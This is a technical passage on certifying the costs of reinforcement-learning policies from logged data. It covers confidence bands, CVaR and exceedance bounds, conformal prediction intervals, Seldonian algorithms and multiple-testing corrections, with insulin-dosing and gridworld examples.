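Chandak and colleagues build a confidence band, a pair of curves F₋ and F₊ that enclose the whole of F with probability at least 1 − δ. The analyst picks key points κ_1, …, κ_K on the cost scale and computes a confidence interval for F at each one, from L_i to U_i, with error probability δ_i. The δ_i add up to at most δ. Because F never decreases, a lower bound at one point is also valid at every higher cost, and an upper bound is valid at every lower cost:

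F₋(x) = the largest L_i among key points κ_i ≤ x

F₊(x) = the smallest U_i among key points κ_i ≥ x

Below the first key point F₋ is 0, above the last F₊ is 1, and both are 1 from C_max on.

The upper bound on any measure is its largest value among the distributions inside the band. For the mean, every quantile and the CVaR, F₋ gives this value because it puts as little probability on low costs as the band allows. The variance is largest for a curve that starts on F₊ and crosses to F₋, putting as much probability as possible at both extremes. All these bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, since they can fail only if F lies outside the band. The analyst can therefore add measures without dividing δ among them, but additional key points use up part of δ.

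In the example at T = 5, one key point at 0 is enough. The empirical Bernstein inequality, applied to the directly weighted exceedances, gives Pr(C > 0) ≤ 0.0356 in a typical log with δ = 0.05, so F₋ is 0.9644 from 0 to 2,000. The upper bounds are:

| Measure | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 71 |
| Probability of a cost above 25 | 0.01 | 0.036 |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0 |
| 99% quantile | 0 | 2,000 |
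| CVaR of the worst 10% | 200 | 712 |
| Variance | 39,600 | 137,000 |

The log is enough to certify that at least 95% of episodes have zero cost, but not that the mean cost is below 25. Certifying that bound on the mean would take about 250,000 episodes.

More key points help when costs vary in size. Suppose 10% of episodes cost 50 and 1% cost 2,000, for a mean of 25. With a single key point at 0, the band has to allow for every costly episode costing 2,000, and the bound on the mean is 314. Adding a second key point at 50, with δ split equally, lowers the bound to 85. Chandak and colleagues use 5% of the episodes to choose about ln(n) key points and their δ_i, and the rest to compute the band. They choose the points that minimize the band's area, but an analyst who cares only about the tail can optimize the CVaR bound instead.

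At each key point they use the truncated bound of Thomas and colleagues. Truncation is safe for F₋ because F₋ is a lower bound, but weighting all the low-cost episodes adds noise, as in the repaired bound on cost. In the first example, the resulting bounds are 0.115 on Pr(C > 0), 231 on the mean, and 2,000 on the CVaR, which is the maximum possible.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, give a closed formula for single decisions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate (capped at 1) is within ε of F at every x, where

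ε = 4 w_max ln(4/δ)/n + 2√(2 w₂ ln(4/δ)/n)

Here w_max is the largest possible weight and w₂ is the average squared weight. They then multiply ε by a constant that depends on the measure: C_max for the mean, C_max/α for the CVaR and 3C_max² for the variance. No such constant exists for a quantile, because a tiny change in F can change it a lot. In the example, the 99% quantile is 0 if 1% of episodes are costly and 2,000 if 1.01% are.

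The formula is simple but loose for rare harm. With one decision and 10,000 logged episodes, ε is 0.079, which allows an error of 158 in the mean and 1,580 in the CVaR of the worst 10%. On the same log, an empirical Bernstein bound at the single key point gives Pr(C > 0) ≤ 0.015 and a mean of at most 30. This bound is tighter because it narrows when the variance is low, as it is for a rare event, while the formula has the same width everywhere.

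### Why the tail needs more data

In the example, a log of 10,000 episodes contains about 100 costly ones. At T = 5, after weighting, these are about as informative as eight costly episodes run under the target policy. At T = 10, nine logs in ten contain no costly episode with ten As. If one does occur, its weight of 357 adds 714 to the estimated CVaR, whose true value is 200.

The division by α also magnifies errors. Huang and colleagues (2022) state that, in the worst case, no estimate of CVaR from a large log can have an error much below a multiple of

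(C_max/α) × √(w₂/n)

At that rate, moving from the worst 10% of episodes to the worst 1% would take 100 times as much data. This overestimates the data needed for small tails, and a step in the proof holds only if α is above roughly 0.15. When the data come from the target policy itself, the typical error of the ordinary estimate is at most about C_max/√(αn), so ten times as much data is enough. Reweighting data from another policy increases the amount needed.

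A model of the environment can reduce the noise, but it has to predict the distribution of the remaining cost rather than just its average. If a step costs c, the total from that step on is at most x exactly when the rest costs at most x − c. Huang and colleagues use this to extend Jiang and Li's doubly robust recursion to F:

D_t(x) = F̂(x | s_t) + ρ_t (D_{t+1}(x − c_t) − F̂(x | s_t, a_t))

Here F̂(x | ·) is the model's prediction. The result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 or decrease as x grows, so they take a running maximum and clip it. They leave open whether density ratios can replace the products of weights here. This is difficult because the chance of exceeding a threshold depends on the cost so far, so the state would have to include that cost.

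### What the experiments found

Chandak and colleagues tested their band on an insulin simulator, a simulated recommender system and a grid where the agent sees only part of the state. They measured returns rather than costs, with δ = 0.05 and 30 trials. The band's bounds on the mean were competitive with the truncated bound, which was designed for the mean, even though the band's bounds held for all the measures at once. Its variance bounds needed up to ten times less data than an earlier specialized method, which squares the weighted mean and so makes the weights even more extreme. Bounds on variance and CVaR tightened more slowly than those on the median. Approximate bootstrap intervals were much tighter.

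Huang and colleagues (2021) converted two classification datasets into single-decision logs, using a behavior policy that followed the target 10% of the time and otherwise chose at random. On the first dataset, the doubly robust estimate of F needed about a tenth as much data as importance sampling to reach the same error. On the second, the model was poor at first, and the doubly robust estimate was better only with more data. The model alone had competitive error on F but relatively high error on the risk measures, because it was wrong in the parts of the distribution that mattered for those measures.

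The 2022 paper's tests used two problems with episodes of up to 200 steps. One was a grid where falling off a cliff has a cost of 100, every other step has a cost of 1, and the agent slips toward the cliff 5% of the time. The other was an insulin simulator with six possible doses. The doubly robust estimates were more accurate than importance sampling on both problems, though the model alone could do better with very little data. On the cliff problem, estimating exceedance directly gave far more accurate results for the mean and CVaR than using 1 − F̂. The model estimated low-cost episodes well and high-cost episodes poorly. These tests measure the error of the estimates, not how often a certificate based on them would be wrong.

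Two recent papers address related problems. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates each candidate policy's reward distribution from single-decision logs and uses a cautious estimate of risk to choose among them. Its bounds remain valid even when the logging policy never takes some of the actions a candidate would take. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) study how to allocate a fixed number of new queries when an analyst can test parts of a system separately. They use a small pilot to find the parts whose uncertainty affects the tail most. When the number of queries is large, one version's error variance is at most twice that of the best possible allocation. The method needs fresh data, so it can't certify a policy from an existing log.

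### Exceedance probability or CVaR

An exceedance probability is the easier of the two to certify. It is the expected value of a cost that is 1 if the episode goes over budget and 0 otherwise, so every bound on J_C applies to it unchanged. The analyst doesn't need to know C_max or quantify how much worse one injury is than another. An exceedance probability ignores severity, but this loses no information when the harm either happens or doesn't.

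An exceedance limit has a serious gap when severity varies, because a policy whose worst 1% of episodes cost 20,000 passes as easily as one whose worst 1% cost 2,000. An optimizer constrained only by this limit has no incentive to make the worst episodes less bad, and may make them worse to gain a little more reward.

CVaR accounts for that severity. A limit on CVaR also implies the other guarantees, because if the worst 10% of episodes cost at most d on average, then the mean is at most d and at most 10% of episodes cost more than d. Limiting only the share of episodes that cost more than d gives a much weaker bound on CVaR. If that share can be as high as p, where p is no larger than α, the CVaR of the worst α share of episodes can be as high as d + (p/α)(C_max − d).

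The CVaR of a total cost is also never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs, so an analyst who bounds the CVaR of each hazard has bounded the CVaR of the total. Quantiles can lack this property. Suppose two independent hazards each cost 2,000 with probability 0.04. Each has a 95% quantile of 0, but at least one occurs 7.8% of the time, so the 95% quantile of the total is 2,000.

The main weakness of a CVaR certificate is its dependence on C_max. If an episode in the first example could cost up to 20,000, although none in the log cost more than 2,000, the single-point bound would rise from 712 to about 7,100. Adding a key point at 2,000 would lower it to about 4,300, most of which would still come from unobserved costs. For deaths or large accidents, people may not agree on a value for C_max.

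CVaR is the better choice when costs have a natural ceiling, such as money lost from a capped account, and exceedance probabilities are better otherwise. An analyst can still learn something about severity from exceedance probabilities by setting limits at several thresholds and checking them all against one band. In the example with two sizes of cost, the band certifies that at most 16.3% of episodes cost anything and at most 4.0% cost more than 50, and neither figure depends on C_max.

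## Prediction intervals for a single episode's cost

The bounds so far describe a policy's costs over many episodes, but a patient about to start a new treatment may care more about her own. A prediction interval is a range that contains the cost of the next episode with a stated probability, while a confidence interval is a range for an average such as J_C. Suppose time with low blood sugar averages 30 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 25. With 10,000 days of records, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 29.5 to 30.5 minutes, but a 95% prediction interval for the next day runs from 0 to about 80. More records would narrow the confidence interval but not the prediction interval, because days differ from one another.

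Prediction intervals don't help much when harm is rare and either happens or doesn't. In the running example 2% of episodes have a cost, so an interval containing only 0 is a valid 95% prediction interval, and it would still be valid if the policy harmed one patient in twenty. A 99% interval would have to contain both 0 and 1. The methods below are more useful for costs that vary in size.

### Split conformal prediction

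Conformal prediction builds these intervals around any predictive model, without assuming a particular distribution of costs. Suppose first that the log comes from the policy that will be deployed. An analyst who wants an upper bound on the next episode's cost can proceed as follows:

1. Fit a model on one part of the log that predicts an episode's cost from its starting state.
2. For each of the n episodes in the other part (the calibration data), compute a score, the actual cost minus the predicted cost.
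3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of new episodes that the bound may miss.
4. Add that score to the model's prediction for the new episode.

Suppose the ten calibration scores, in minutes, are −12, −8, −5, −3, 0, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 20. For α = 0.2 the rank is 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The ninth score is 11, so if the model predicts 30 minutes for a new patient, the bound is 41 minutes.

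This works because the new episode's score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places among the ten old scores and itself, so it is at or below the ninth-smallest old score with probability 9/11, or 82%. A poor model makes the bound loose but not invalid. For α = 0.1 the bound uses the largest score and rises to 50 minutes. For α = 0.05 it would need an eleventh score, and there are only ten, so the bound is infinite. A 95% bound needs at least 19 calibration episodes.

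### Correcting for a change of policy

When the log comes from another policy, the new episode's score is no longer equally likely to have each rank among the calibration scores. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each calibration score a weight w_i and the new episode a weight w_new. Score i gets the share w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + w_new), and the new episode's share goes to an infinite score. The bound uses the smallest score at which the cumulative share reaches 1 − α.

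In the example, suppose the new policy makes outcomes with the four largest scores twice as likely and the others a third as likely. The ten weights add up to 10, and a large new score would have weight 2. The cumulative share of the total weight is 0.67 at a score of 11 and 0.83 at 20, so the 80% bound rises from 41 to 50 minutes and the 90% bound is infinite.

These weights compare outcomes rather than actions. The weight w(x,y) is the probability of total cost y from starting state x under the target policy, divided by its probability under the behavior policy. Because the new episode's cost isn't known yet, the analyst tries each possible y and keeps it if its score is within the bound calculated with its weight.

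### One decision

Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, apply this to single decisions. They use part of the log to learn the behavior policy and the distribution of outcomes after each action, then compute the weights from both. With exact weights, the interval contains the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α for any amount of data. With estimated weights ŵ, the guarantee drops to 1 − α − Δ_w, where

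Δ_w = ½ × the average of |ŵ − w| over the behavior policy's outcomes

The experiment tested 90% intervals on simulated data with four possible actions and 5,000 calibration points. The table gives results for the target policy furthest from the behavior policy.

| Method | Share of new outcomes covered | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal | 0.91 | 10.0 |
| Conformal, no correction | 0.85 | 9.0 |
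| Learned outcome model alone | 0.87 | 8.3 |
| Reweighted quantiles | 0.94 | 43.1 |

The last method gives everyone the same interval, so that interval has to be wide enough for the most variable cases. Intervals that ignore the change of policy aren't always too narrow. On a dataset of website recommendations, they covered 96% of outcomes at the largest policy change.

### Several decisions

Learning the whole distribution of outcomes is difficult, and Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-policy Prediction*, found that the method of Taufiq and colleagues was sensitive to errors in the learned distribution. Zhang, Shi and Luo's method needs only the action probabilities. For each logged decision, it draws a second action with probabilities proportional to π_e/π_b, and it keeps the episode only if every drawn action matches the logged one. For a given starting state, the outcomes of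 the kept episodes have the same distribution as under the target policy. Episodes from some starting states are kept more often than others, and weighted conformal prediction corrects for this. If the analyst knows the behavior policy, coverage is at least 1 − α for any log size.

The number of kept episodes falls quickly with the horizon. In the running example, each drawn action matches the logged one half the time, so a log of 10,000 episodes leaves about 312 at T = 5 and ten at T = 10, which is too few for a 95% interval. At T = 20, only about one such log in a hundred leaves any. Zhang and colleagues also propose a version that weights every episode instead of discarding some, and another that repeats the draw many times and combines the intervals. Both help somewhat, but neither removes the curse of horizon.

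In simulations with one or two decisions and 2,000 observations, the new method's 90% intervals mostly achieved the intended coverage. They generally did so with three to five decisions as well. Intervals adapted from importance sampling and doubly robust estimates of the average covered far too few outcomes, because they did not account for how much individual outcomes vary. On data from a short-video app, where the company had randomized which users saw a pop-up, the new method's four versions covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of outcomes.

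### Markov decision processes

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, work with longer episodes. Their intervals apply to the next episode's total because they calibrate on the totals of single episodes, although they describe the intervals as being for the value function, which is an average. They show that w(x,y) equals the average importance weight of the logged episodes that start in x and have total y. The analyst can estimate this average from a separate part of the log, and the guarantee is again 1 − α − Δ_w.

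When there are finitely many starting states and totals, they bound the loss by

Δ_w ≤ 0.63 × (M − m) × |X| × |Y| / √N

Here M and m are the largest and smallest possible importance weights, |X| and |Y| are the numbers of starting states and totals, and N is the number of episodes with the least common pair. In the running example at T = 5, the bound is about 1.7, which is too large to guarantee any coverage. If all 10,000 episodes are used to estimate the weights, the actual Δ_w is about 0.015, so a 95% interval would still cover at least about 93.5% of episodes. But the analyst can't calculate Δ_w without knowing the true weights.

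Actions don't affect the cost in this example, so the true w(x,y) is 1 at every horizon. But an analyst who doesn't know this has to estimate w(x,y) by averaging the raw importance weights.

The experiments used a simulated warehouse, where an agent decides each day how many items to order. The behavior policy picked a random order 40% of the time and the best order otherwise. The target policies picked a random order 15% to 65% of the time, depending on the policy. For the 65% policy, the largest possible importance weight is about 16,000 after 20 decisions and 270 million after 40.

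Foffano and colleagues found that the usual score keeps the interval centered on the behavior policy's outcomes, so it has to be very wide when the two policies differ. Using separate quantiles for the lower and upper ends let the interval shift and made it shorter. With 20 decisions per episode, the usual score kept 90% coverage by widening the interval, and the new scores did better with shorter intervals. A bootstrap method without a guarantee lost coverage quickly as the policies diverged, especially with 40 decisions.

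### When the interval becomes infinite

An analyst who knows the action probabilities can avoid estimating w(x,y) by giving each logged episode its own importance weight and the new episode the largest possible weight. This is valid because a larger new weight can only raise the bound. In the running example, the infinite score's share of the total weight is about 0.2% at T = 5, 3.4% at T = 10 and over 90% at T = 20. A 95% bound at T = 20 is therefore the largest possible cost, whatever the log contains.

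*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) constructs prediction intervals for infinite horizons by calibrating an estimate of the return distribution. Calibration can correct errors in the estimate, but the analyst still has to correct for the difference between the logging policy and the new one.

### What the 90% refers to

A 90% prediction interval contains an episode's cost 90% of the time on average over starting states. It could cover every episode for 90% of patients and none for the other 10%. Taufiq and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee the stated coverage for each starting state without further assumptions. They prove that coverage in each state approaches the stated level as the log grows, but only if the analyst can accurately estimate the target policy's quantiles in every state, which they call a strong assumption. An analyst can calibrate separately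 for each group of patients, but small groups may have too few episodes to give a finite interval.

The 90% coverage is also an average over logs. In the ten-score example, the 80% bound covers 82% of new episodes on average, but in about 15% of calibration sets it covers fewer than 70%. A hospital that draws one of those sets would have that low coverage for all its later patients. With 1,000 calibration episodes from the same policy, the coverage of a 90% bound would rarely be more than two percentage points from 90%.

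A certificate at level δ limits how often the log leads to a bad result. The distribution-wide bands described earlier do this for quantiles, but their bounds are the same for every patient. In *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2025) construct patient-specific intervals for single decisions. These intervals have the stated coverage with high probability over the log.

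### Conformal Policy Control

Two papers from 2026 use conformal calibration to decide how to act. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy π_0, which the user already knows to be within the cost limit d, and a new policy π_1 trained for reward. They limit how much more often the new policy can choose an action than the safe one does. The capped policy chooses action a with probability proportional to

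min( π_1(a|x), β × π_0(a|x) )

The capped policy matches the safe policy when β is small and the new policy when β is large. Suppose action A leads to harm with probability 0.07 and action B with probability 0.01. The safe policy picks each action half the time, for an expected cost of 0.04, and the new policy picks A 90% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.064. With β = 0.4, the capped policy picks A two-thirds of the time, and its expected cost is exactly 0.05.

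The analyst doesn't know these probabilities of harm, so she calibrates β on data from the safe policy. For each β, starting from the smallest, she reweights the logged costs to match the capped policy and adds one imaginary episode with the largest possible cost, B, and the largest possible weight. She stops the first time the weighted average exceeds d and uses the last β that passed, because searching all values for the largest β that passes would favor estimates that happen to be too low.

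Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most

d + max(d, B − d) × ε

Here ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration point is replaced. With d = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the guarantee is 0.069, which is above the limit. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these take too long to compute, so practical implementations use approximate ones.

The expectation is over the calibration data as well as the next context and action. A procedure that returned a policy with cost 0.5 on one log in ten, and a zero-cost policy otherwise, would have an expected cost of 0.05. Seldonian algorithms, the subject of the next section, instead limit the probability of returning an unsafe policy. Markov's inequality gives a guarantee of that kind from a bound on expected cost, but using it to ensure that the cost exceeds 0.05 with probability at most 0.05 requires an expected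 cost of at most 0.0025.

In one experiment, a program chose which data points to label next, and the method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the target of 20% on three datasets. The resulting model was sometimes more accurate than without the constraint. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a test that imitates protein design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became invalid. The method kept this rate near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% sometimes gave better final results than no control. An invalid sequence only wastes an evaluation, so these limits are far looser than anyone would accept for injuries.

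The method can allow less at long horizons. In the running example at T = 20, an analyst can treat the list of 20 actions as one action because the policies choose without looking at the state. Even if the weighted average cost equals its true value of 0.02, the imaginary episode keeps β at about 70 with 10,000 logged episodes. Only about 6% of the capped policy's episodes then have 18 or more As, compared with 68% for the target policy. In the insulin case, an analyst can't draw the whole list in advance because each dose depends on the latest blood sugar.

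### Conformal policy learning

Treating everyone can improve the average outcome and still harm many people, as when a treatment helps 60% of them and harms the other 40% by the same amount. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) limits the harm rate, which is the probability that a treatment rule treats the next person and she does worse than she would have without treatment. The paper considers one yes-or-no treatment with a good or bad outcome.

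Nobody can observe this harm directly, because each person is either treated or not. Their method therefore counts a person as potentially harmed if she was treated and did badly, or was untreated and did well. A model fitted on separate data ranks people by how promising treatment looks for them. For a new person, the method computes

p = (1 + k) / (1 + m)

where m is the number of calibration people and k is the number of them who were potentially harmed and look at least as promising as she does. It treats her only if p is at most the limit on the harm rate. With 99 calibration people and a limit of 0.1, she gets the treatment if k is at most nine.

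The method is cautious because it counts everyone who might have been harmed. To limit the overcount, it uses only the trial arm that gives the lower upper bound on harm for each kind of person. If 95% of a group do well with treatment and 80% do well without it, the upper bound on the share harmed is 5% from the treated arm and 80% from the untreated arm, so the method uses the treated arm.

In a randomized trial with known treatment probabilities, the coverage guarantee is exact for any sample size, even if the model is poor. The probability is over random draws of both the trial data and the next person. With observational data, the guarantee holds only in the limit of a large sample, and only if there are no unmeasured confounders and either the treatment probabilities or the outcome models are estimated consistently.

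Jin and Egami simulated trials with 500 to 2,000 people and a harm rate limit of 0.1, making harm as common as it could be given the observable data. Over 200 runs, the method's harm rate stayed close to the limit, and its average outcomes were near the best possible under that limit. Three alternatives far exceeded the limit, although one wasn't designed to control harm and another relied on an assumption that the simulation violated.

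The limit applies to everyone the rule considers, not just those it treats. If the rule treats 20% of people, a harm rate limit of 0.1 allows half of those treated to be harmed. Treating a random tenth of people would also satisfy the limit, even if the treatment harmed all of them.

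## Choosing a policy and testing it on separate data

The bounds in the earlier sections hold for a target policy that the analyst chose before looking at the data used to test it. Usually, though, she wants to use the log to find a policy that earns more reward within the cost limit. Searching the log for that policy can invalidate a bound computed from the same data.

### Why searching breaks the guarantee

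If an analyst tests 20 unsafe policies, each on its own independent log, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A procedure that returns any policy that passes is therefore wrong 64% of the time, although each test is wrong only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

In practice all 20 tests use the same log, so their results depend on one another. If the policies are nearly identical, they pass or fail together, and the chance of at least one error stays near 5%. If each policy wrongly passes on a different set of unlucky logs, the chances add up to 100%. The analyst doesn't know which case she is in, so she can rely only on the union bound, under which the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. That sum is 100% here, so the bound doesn't limit the chance of an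 error.

An optimizer also tends to select policies whose cost is underestimated by chance. If 20 policies have the same true cost and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate is on average 1.9 standard errors below that cost. A 95% upper bound adds only 1.6 standard errors to the estimate, so the bound for the chosen policy is usually below its true cost.

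### Search on a fifth, test on the rest

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues split the log. They use a fifth of the episodes to search for one candidate policy, then run one safety test on the rest. They return the candidate if it passes and No Solution Found otherwise. The search can compare millions of policies by any method, because the test episodes don't influence the choice. The test therefore evaluates one fixed policy on fresh data, and it passes an unsafe policy with probability at most δ.

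The search should look for a policy that will pass the test, since a better policy that fails is of no use. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the training episodes to predict the result of the test. They compute the bound from the training episodes, but use the number of test episodes in the margin. In the running example at T = 5, the search gets 2,000 of the 10,000 logged episodes and the test gets 8,000. The bound for the 2,000 training episodes would typically be 0.131, but the predicted bound for the test is 0.055.

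Their limit is a minimum on reward. If a policy's predicted lower bound on reward is above that minimum, the search scores the policy by its estimated reward. Otherwise, the score is the predicted bound. This steers the search toward policies that should pass the test, and then toward those with the highest estimated reward. For a cost limit d, the condition would be that the predicted upper bound on cost is at most d.

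With few training episodes, the search tends to overfit. It finds a policy that looks excellent and seems certain to pass, and the policy then fails. To limit this, Thomas and colleagues consider only mixtures of a new policy and the initial one,

α × π(a|s) + (1 − α) × π_0(a|s)

With α = 0.5, if the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the new policy must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Cross-validation sets α by repeatedly searching for a policy on most of the training episodes and scoring the result on the rest.

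### What the experiments found

The experiments used a four-by-four grid, mountain car and a simulation of targeted advertising built from a company's data. The minimum acceptable performance was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and δ was 0.05. On mountain car, the version with the exact truncated bound never changed the policy with 50 episodes, while the bootstrap version could find improvements with as few as 50. The exact version first found improvements at about 900 episodes, or 400 with cross-validation. With 5,000 episodes, both versions and a third that used a t-test found an optimal policy.

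There were no wrong acceptances on the grid or in the advertising problem, and the rate on mountain car was below 0.6% for every version. The advertising problem had only ten trials, and ten without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%. All of these tests concern lower bounds on reward, so they are weak evidence about upper bounds on a rare cost.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas and other colleagues later generalized the method to any measure of harm that a user might care about. Thomas and colleagues call the result a Seldonian algorithm, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The designer of such an algorithm tries to solve this problem:

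maximize f(a) over algorithms a, subject to Pr(g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ_i for every i

Each constraint has the form of the guarantee defined earlier, with g_i measuring one kind of harm. The function f measures how useful the algorithm's output is.

The search is over algorithms instead of policies because δ describes how often a procedure errs, not any one policy. Accepting any policy that the data suggest is safe with 95% confidence would bring back the multiple comparisons problem. With N policies to choose from, the chance of returning an unsafe one can be as large as N × δ. Constraining the algorithm avoids this because the constraint covers the search and the test together.

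Each constraint has its own δ_i and a separate guarantee. With three hazards and δ_i = 0.05 for each, the chance of exceeding at least one limit can be as high as 15%. A user who wants 95% confidence that all three limits hold at once has to express this as a single constraint.

Users define the harm themselves. For sequences of decisions, they can label the logged episodes that contain it, and for a classifier, they can type an inequality. In an example from UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website by the same researchers, the user requires the false negative rates for men and women to differ by at most 0.1. The guarantee covers only the harms the user specifies, a limit Thomas and colleagues acknowledge.

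If a user asks for something impossible, such as two conflicting fairness conditions, the algorithm should return No Solution Found with high probability. The objective f should give a low score to an algorithm that always returns No Solution Found.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian only if its bounds are exact, such as those from Hoeffding's inequality, and quasi-Seldonian if they are approximate, such as those from a t-test. They ask researchers to state the false assumptions behind a quasi-Seldonian algorithm. They also warn against calling one Seldonian on the condition that the averages are normally distributed, because on real problems they are only approximately so. I think cost certificates should follow the same practice, since a reader who sees "95%" can't tell which kind of bound was used.

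### The diabetes experiment

The best-known test of the framework is a simulation of insulin dosing. The bolus calculator sets the dose by the formula

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

where CF and CR are two settings that depend on the patient. If CR is too low, the patient gets too much insulin. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for early tests of such treatments. In their main experiment the patient was one simulated adult. Each logged day used a pair of settings drawn at random from a range that a physician might propose, and this range included some dangerous settings. Without this random variation, support would fail.

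The reward penalized blood sugar readings far from the target, and penalized low readings twice as heavily as high ones. The constraint required the new policy not to increase a separate measure that counted only low readings. The algorithm could choose among 27 candidate policies, each of which draws the settings from a quarter of the original range.

In this experiment, Thomas and colleagues tested all 27 candidates on the whole log instead of splitting it, because the candidates were fixed in advance. They used t-tests and divided δ = 0.05 by 28, for the 27 candidates and the initial policy. The algorithm then returned the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those that passed. Splitting the month of data would have left about six days for choosing among the candidates.

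The design also avoids the curse of horizon, because the settings stay the same all day and each day counts as one decision. Every logged day with settings inside a candidate's range gets the same weight, so the estimate for a candidate starts as an average over about a quarter of the logged days. This average is then corrected using a model of a similar patient.

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data and compared the algorithm with an unconstrained version that chose the candidate with the highest estimated reward. The constrained algorithm started changing the policy with as little as one month of data, and always changed it with about five months. It never increased the measure of low blood sugar. Zero errors in 200 trials is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%, well below the permitted 5%.

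The unconstrained version always returned a new policy, and with little data that policy often made low blood sugar more common, even though the reward penalized low blood sugar. Sometimes it even lowered the reward it was meant to raise. By about 75 days the unconstrained version's error rate had fallen to 5% or less, and around then the constrained algorithm began to return new policies frequently. The guarantee therefore caused little delay in this case, because the constrained algorithm mostly withheld new policies while the unconstrained one was still unreliable.

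The constraint did not cover high blood sugar, and the constrained algorithm often increased the time that the patient spent in that state. When Thomas and colleagues replaced the constraint with one on high blood sugar, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. This was the right answer, because they had checked that each of the 27 candidates would either violate the new constraint or reduce the reward. They repeated the experiment on ten simulated adults with four versions of the constraint, and the error rate was well below 5% in every case. These results come from a simulator with a simple dosing formula, and Thomas and colleagues say that nobody should use the policies on patients.

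### What the split costs

Setting aside a fifth of the log weakens the safety test. In the empirical Bernstein bound, the variance term grows by 12% and the term with the largest weight by 25%. The alternative in the diabetes experiment is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, this increases the variance term by 35% and the other term by 81%. The number of episodes needed is proportional to ln(2/δ), so for this bound the split gives a tighter test whenever there are at least three candidates.

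The table shows how many episodes it takes before the running example's target policy at T = 5 typically passes the limit of 0.05.

| Method | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | 9,800 |
| Search on a fifth, test on the rest | 12,200 |
| Bonferroni, 20 candidates | 17,700 |
| Bonferroni, 1,000 candidates | 28,100 |
| Bonferroni, 1 million candidates | 46,400 |

The Bonferroni correction grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it requires a finite list, and a policy class with continuous parameters contains infinitely many policies. It is also too conservative when many candidates are similar, because it adds their error probabilities even though the errors mostly happen together.

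The search may also choose the wrong candidate, a drawback of splitting that the table leaves out. Suppose one candidate has a cost of 0.02, 19 others have a cost of 0.06, and all are as far from the log as the running example's target. With 2,000 training episodes, the standard error for an unsafe candidate is about 0.019, so the lowest of the 19 unsafe estimates can easily fall below the safe candidate's. The analyst then submits an unsafe policy, the test most likely rejects it, and she gets No Solution Found even though her list included a safe policy. Under Bonferroni, she would have tested the safe policy too.

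### Testing in a fixed order

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed Learn-then-Test in 2021 to choose a setting for a model that has already been trained. The analyst treats each candidate as a hypothesis ("this policy exceeds the limit") and uses a multiple-testing method to decide which hypotheses to reject. One such method, Bonferroni, divides δ among the candidates. If the candidates have a natural order, the analyst can instead fix that order without looking at the test data, test each candidate at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. This procedure can certify an unsafe policy only if it wrongly certifies the first unsafe policy in the order, which happens with probability at most δ.

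In off-policy evaluation, a natural order starts with the policies closest to the behavior policy, since their margins are narrowest. Suppose the running example, with T = 10 and 10,000 episodes, has 40 candidates that choose action A with probability 0.51, 0.52 and so on up to 0.90. In a typical log, fixed-order testing certifies every candidate up to 0.69, while splitting reaches 0.67 at best and Bonferroni reaches 0.64. However, testing stops at the first failure, so if a candidate near the start fails, either by chance or because it is unsafe, none of the later ones can be certified.

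### Selecting and testing on the same data

Two recent methods use the whole log both to choose a policy and to test it. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) consider single decisions and a finite list of policies. They want to improve one outcome while keeping others, called guardrails, from getting much worse than under a baseline policy. Their example is a company that wants its text messages to keep more users without costing much more to send.

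One method relies on algorithmic stability, an idea from privacy research. If the selection includes enough random noise, no single record can change the result much, so the selected policy can't closely fit the chance features of the log. In a simple version of the argument, suppose that any combination of a log and a selected policy is at most e^ε times as likely as it would be if the selection had used a different, independent log. Then an error is also at most e^ε times as likely, so testing at δ/e^ε keeps its probability at or below δ. With ε = 1, this widens the variance term by 13%, about as much as splitting the data would, but the selection can use all the data.

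Cho and colleagues use noisy selection to get a short list of policies, and compute bounds that hold for every policy on it. One version is valid for any sample size, and a less conservative one is valid only for large samples. On data from a text-message experiment, they report that the method detected acceptable policies up to 300% more often than other approaches, and that the gains from the chosen policies were up to 150% larger. This case is hard for data splitting because there are many policies and the effects are small relative to the noise. The method doesn't cover sequences of decisions.

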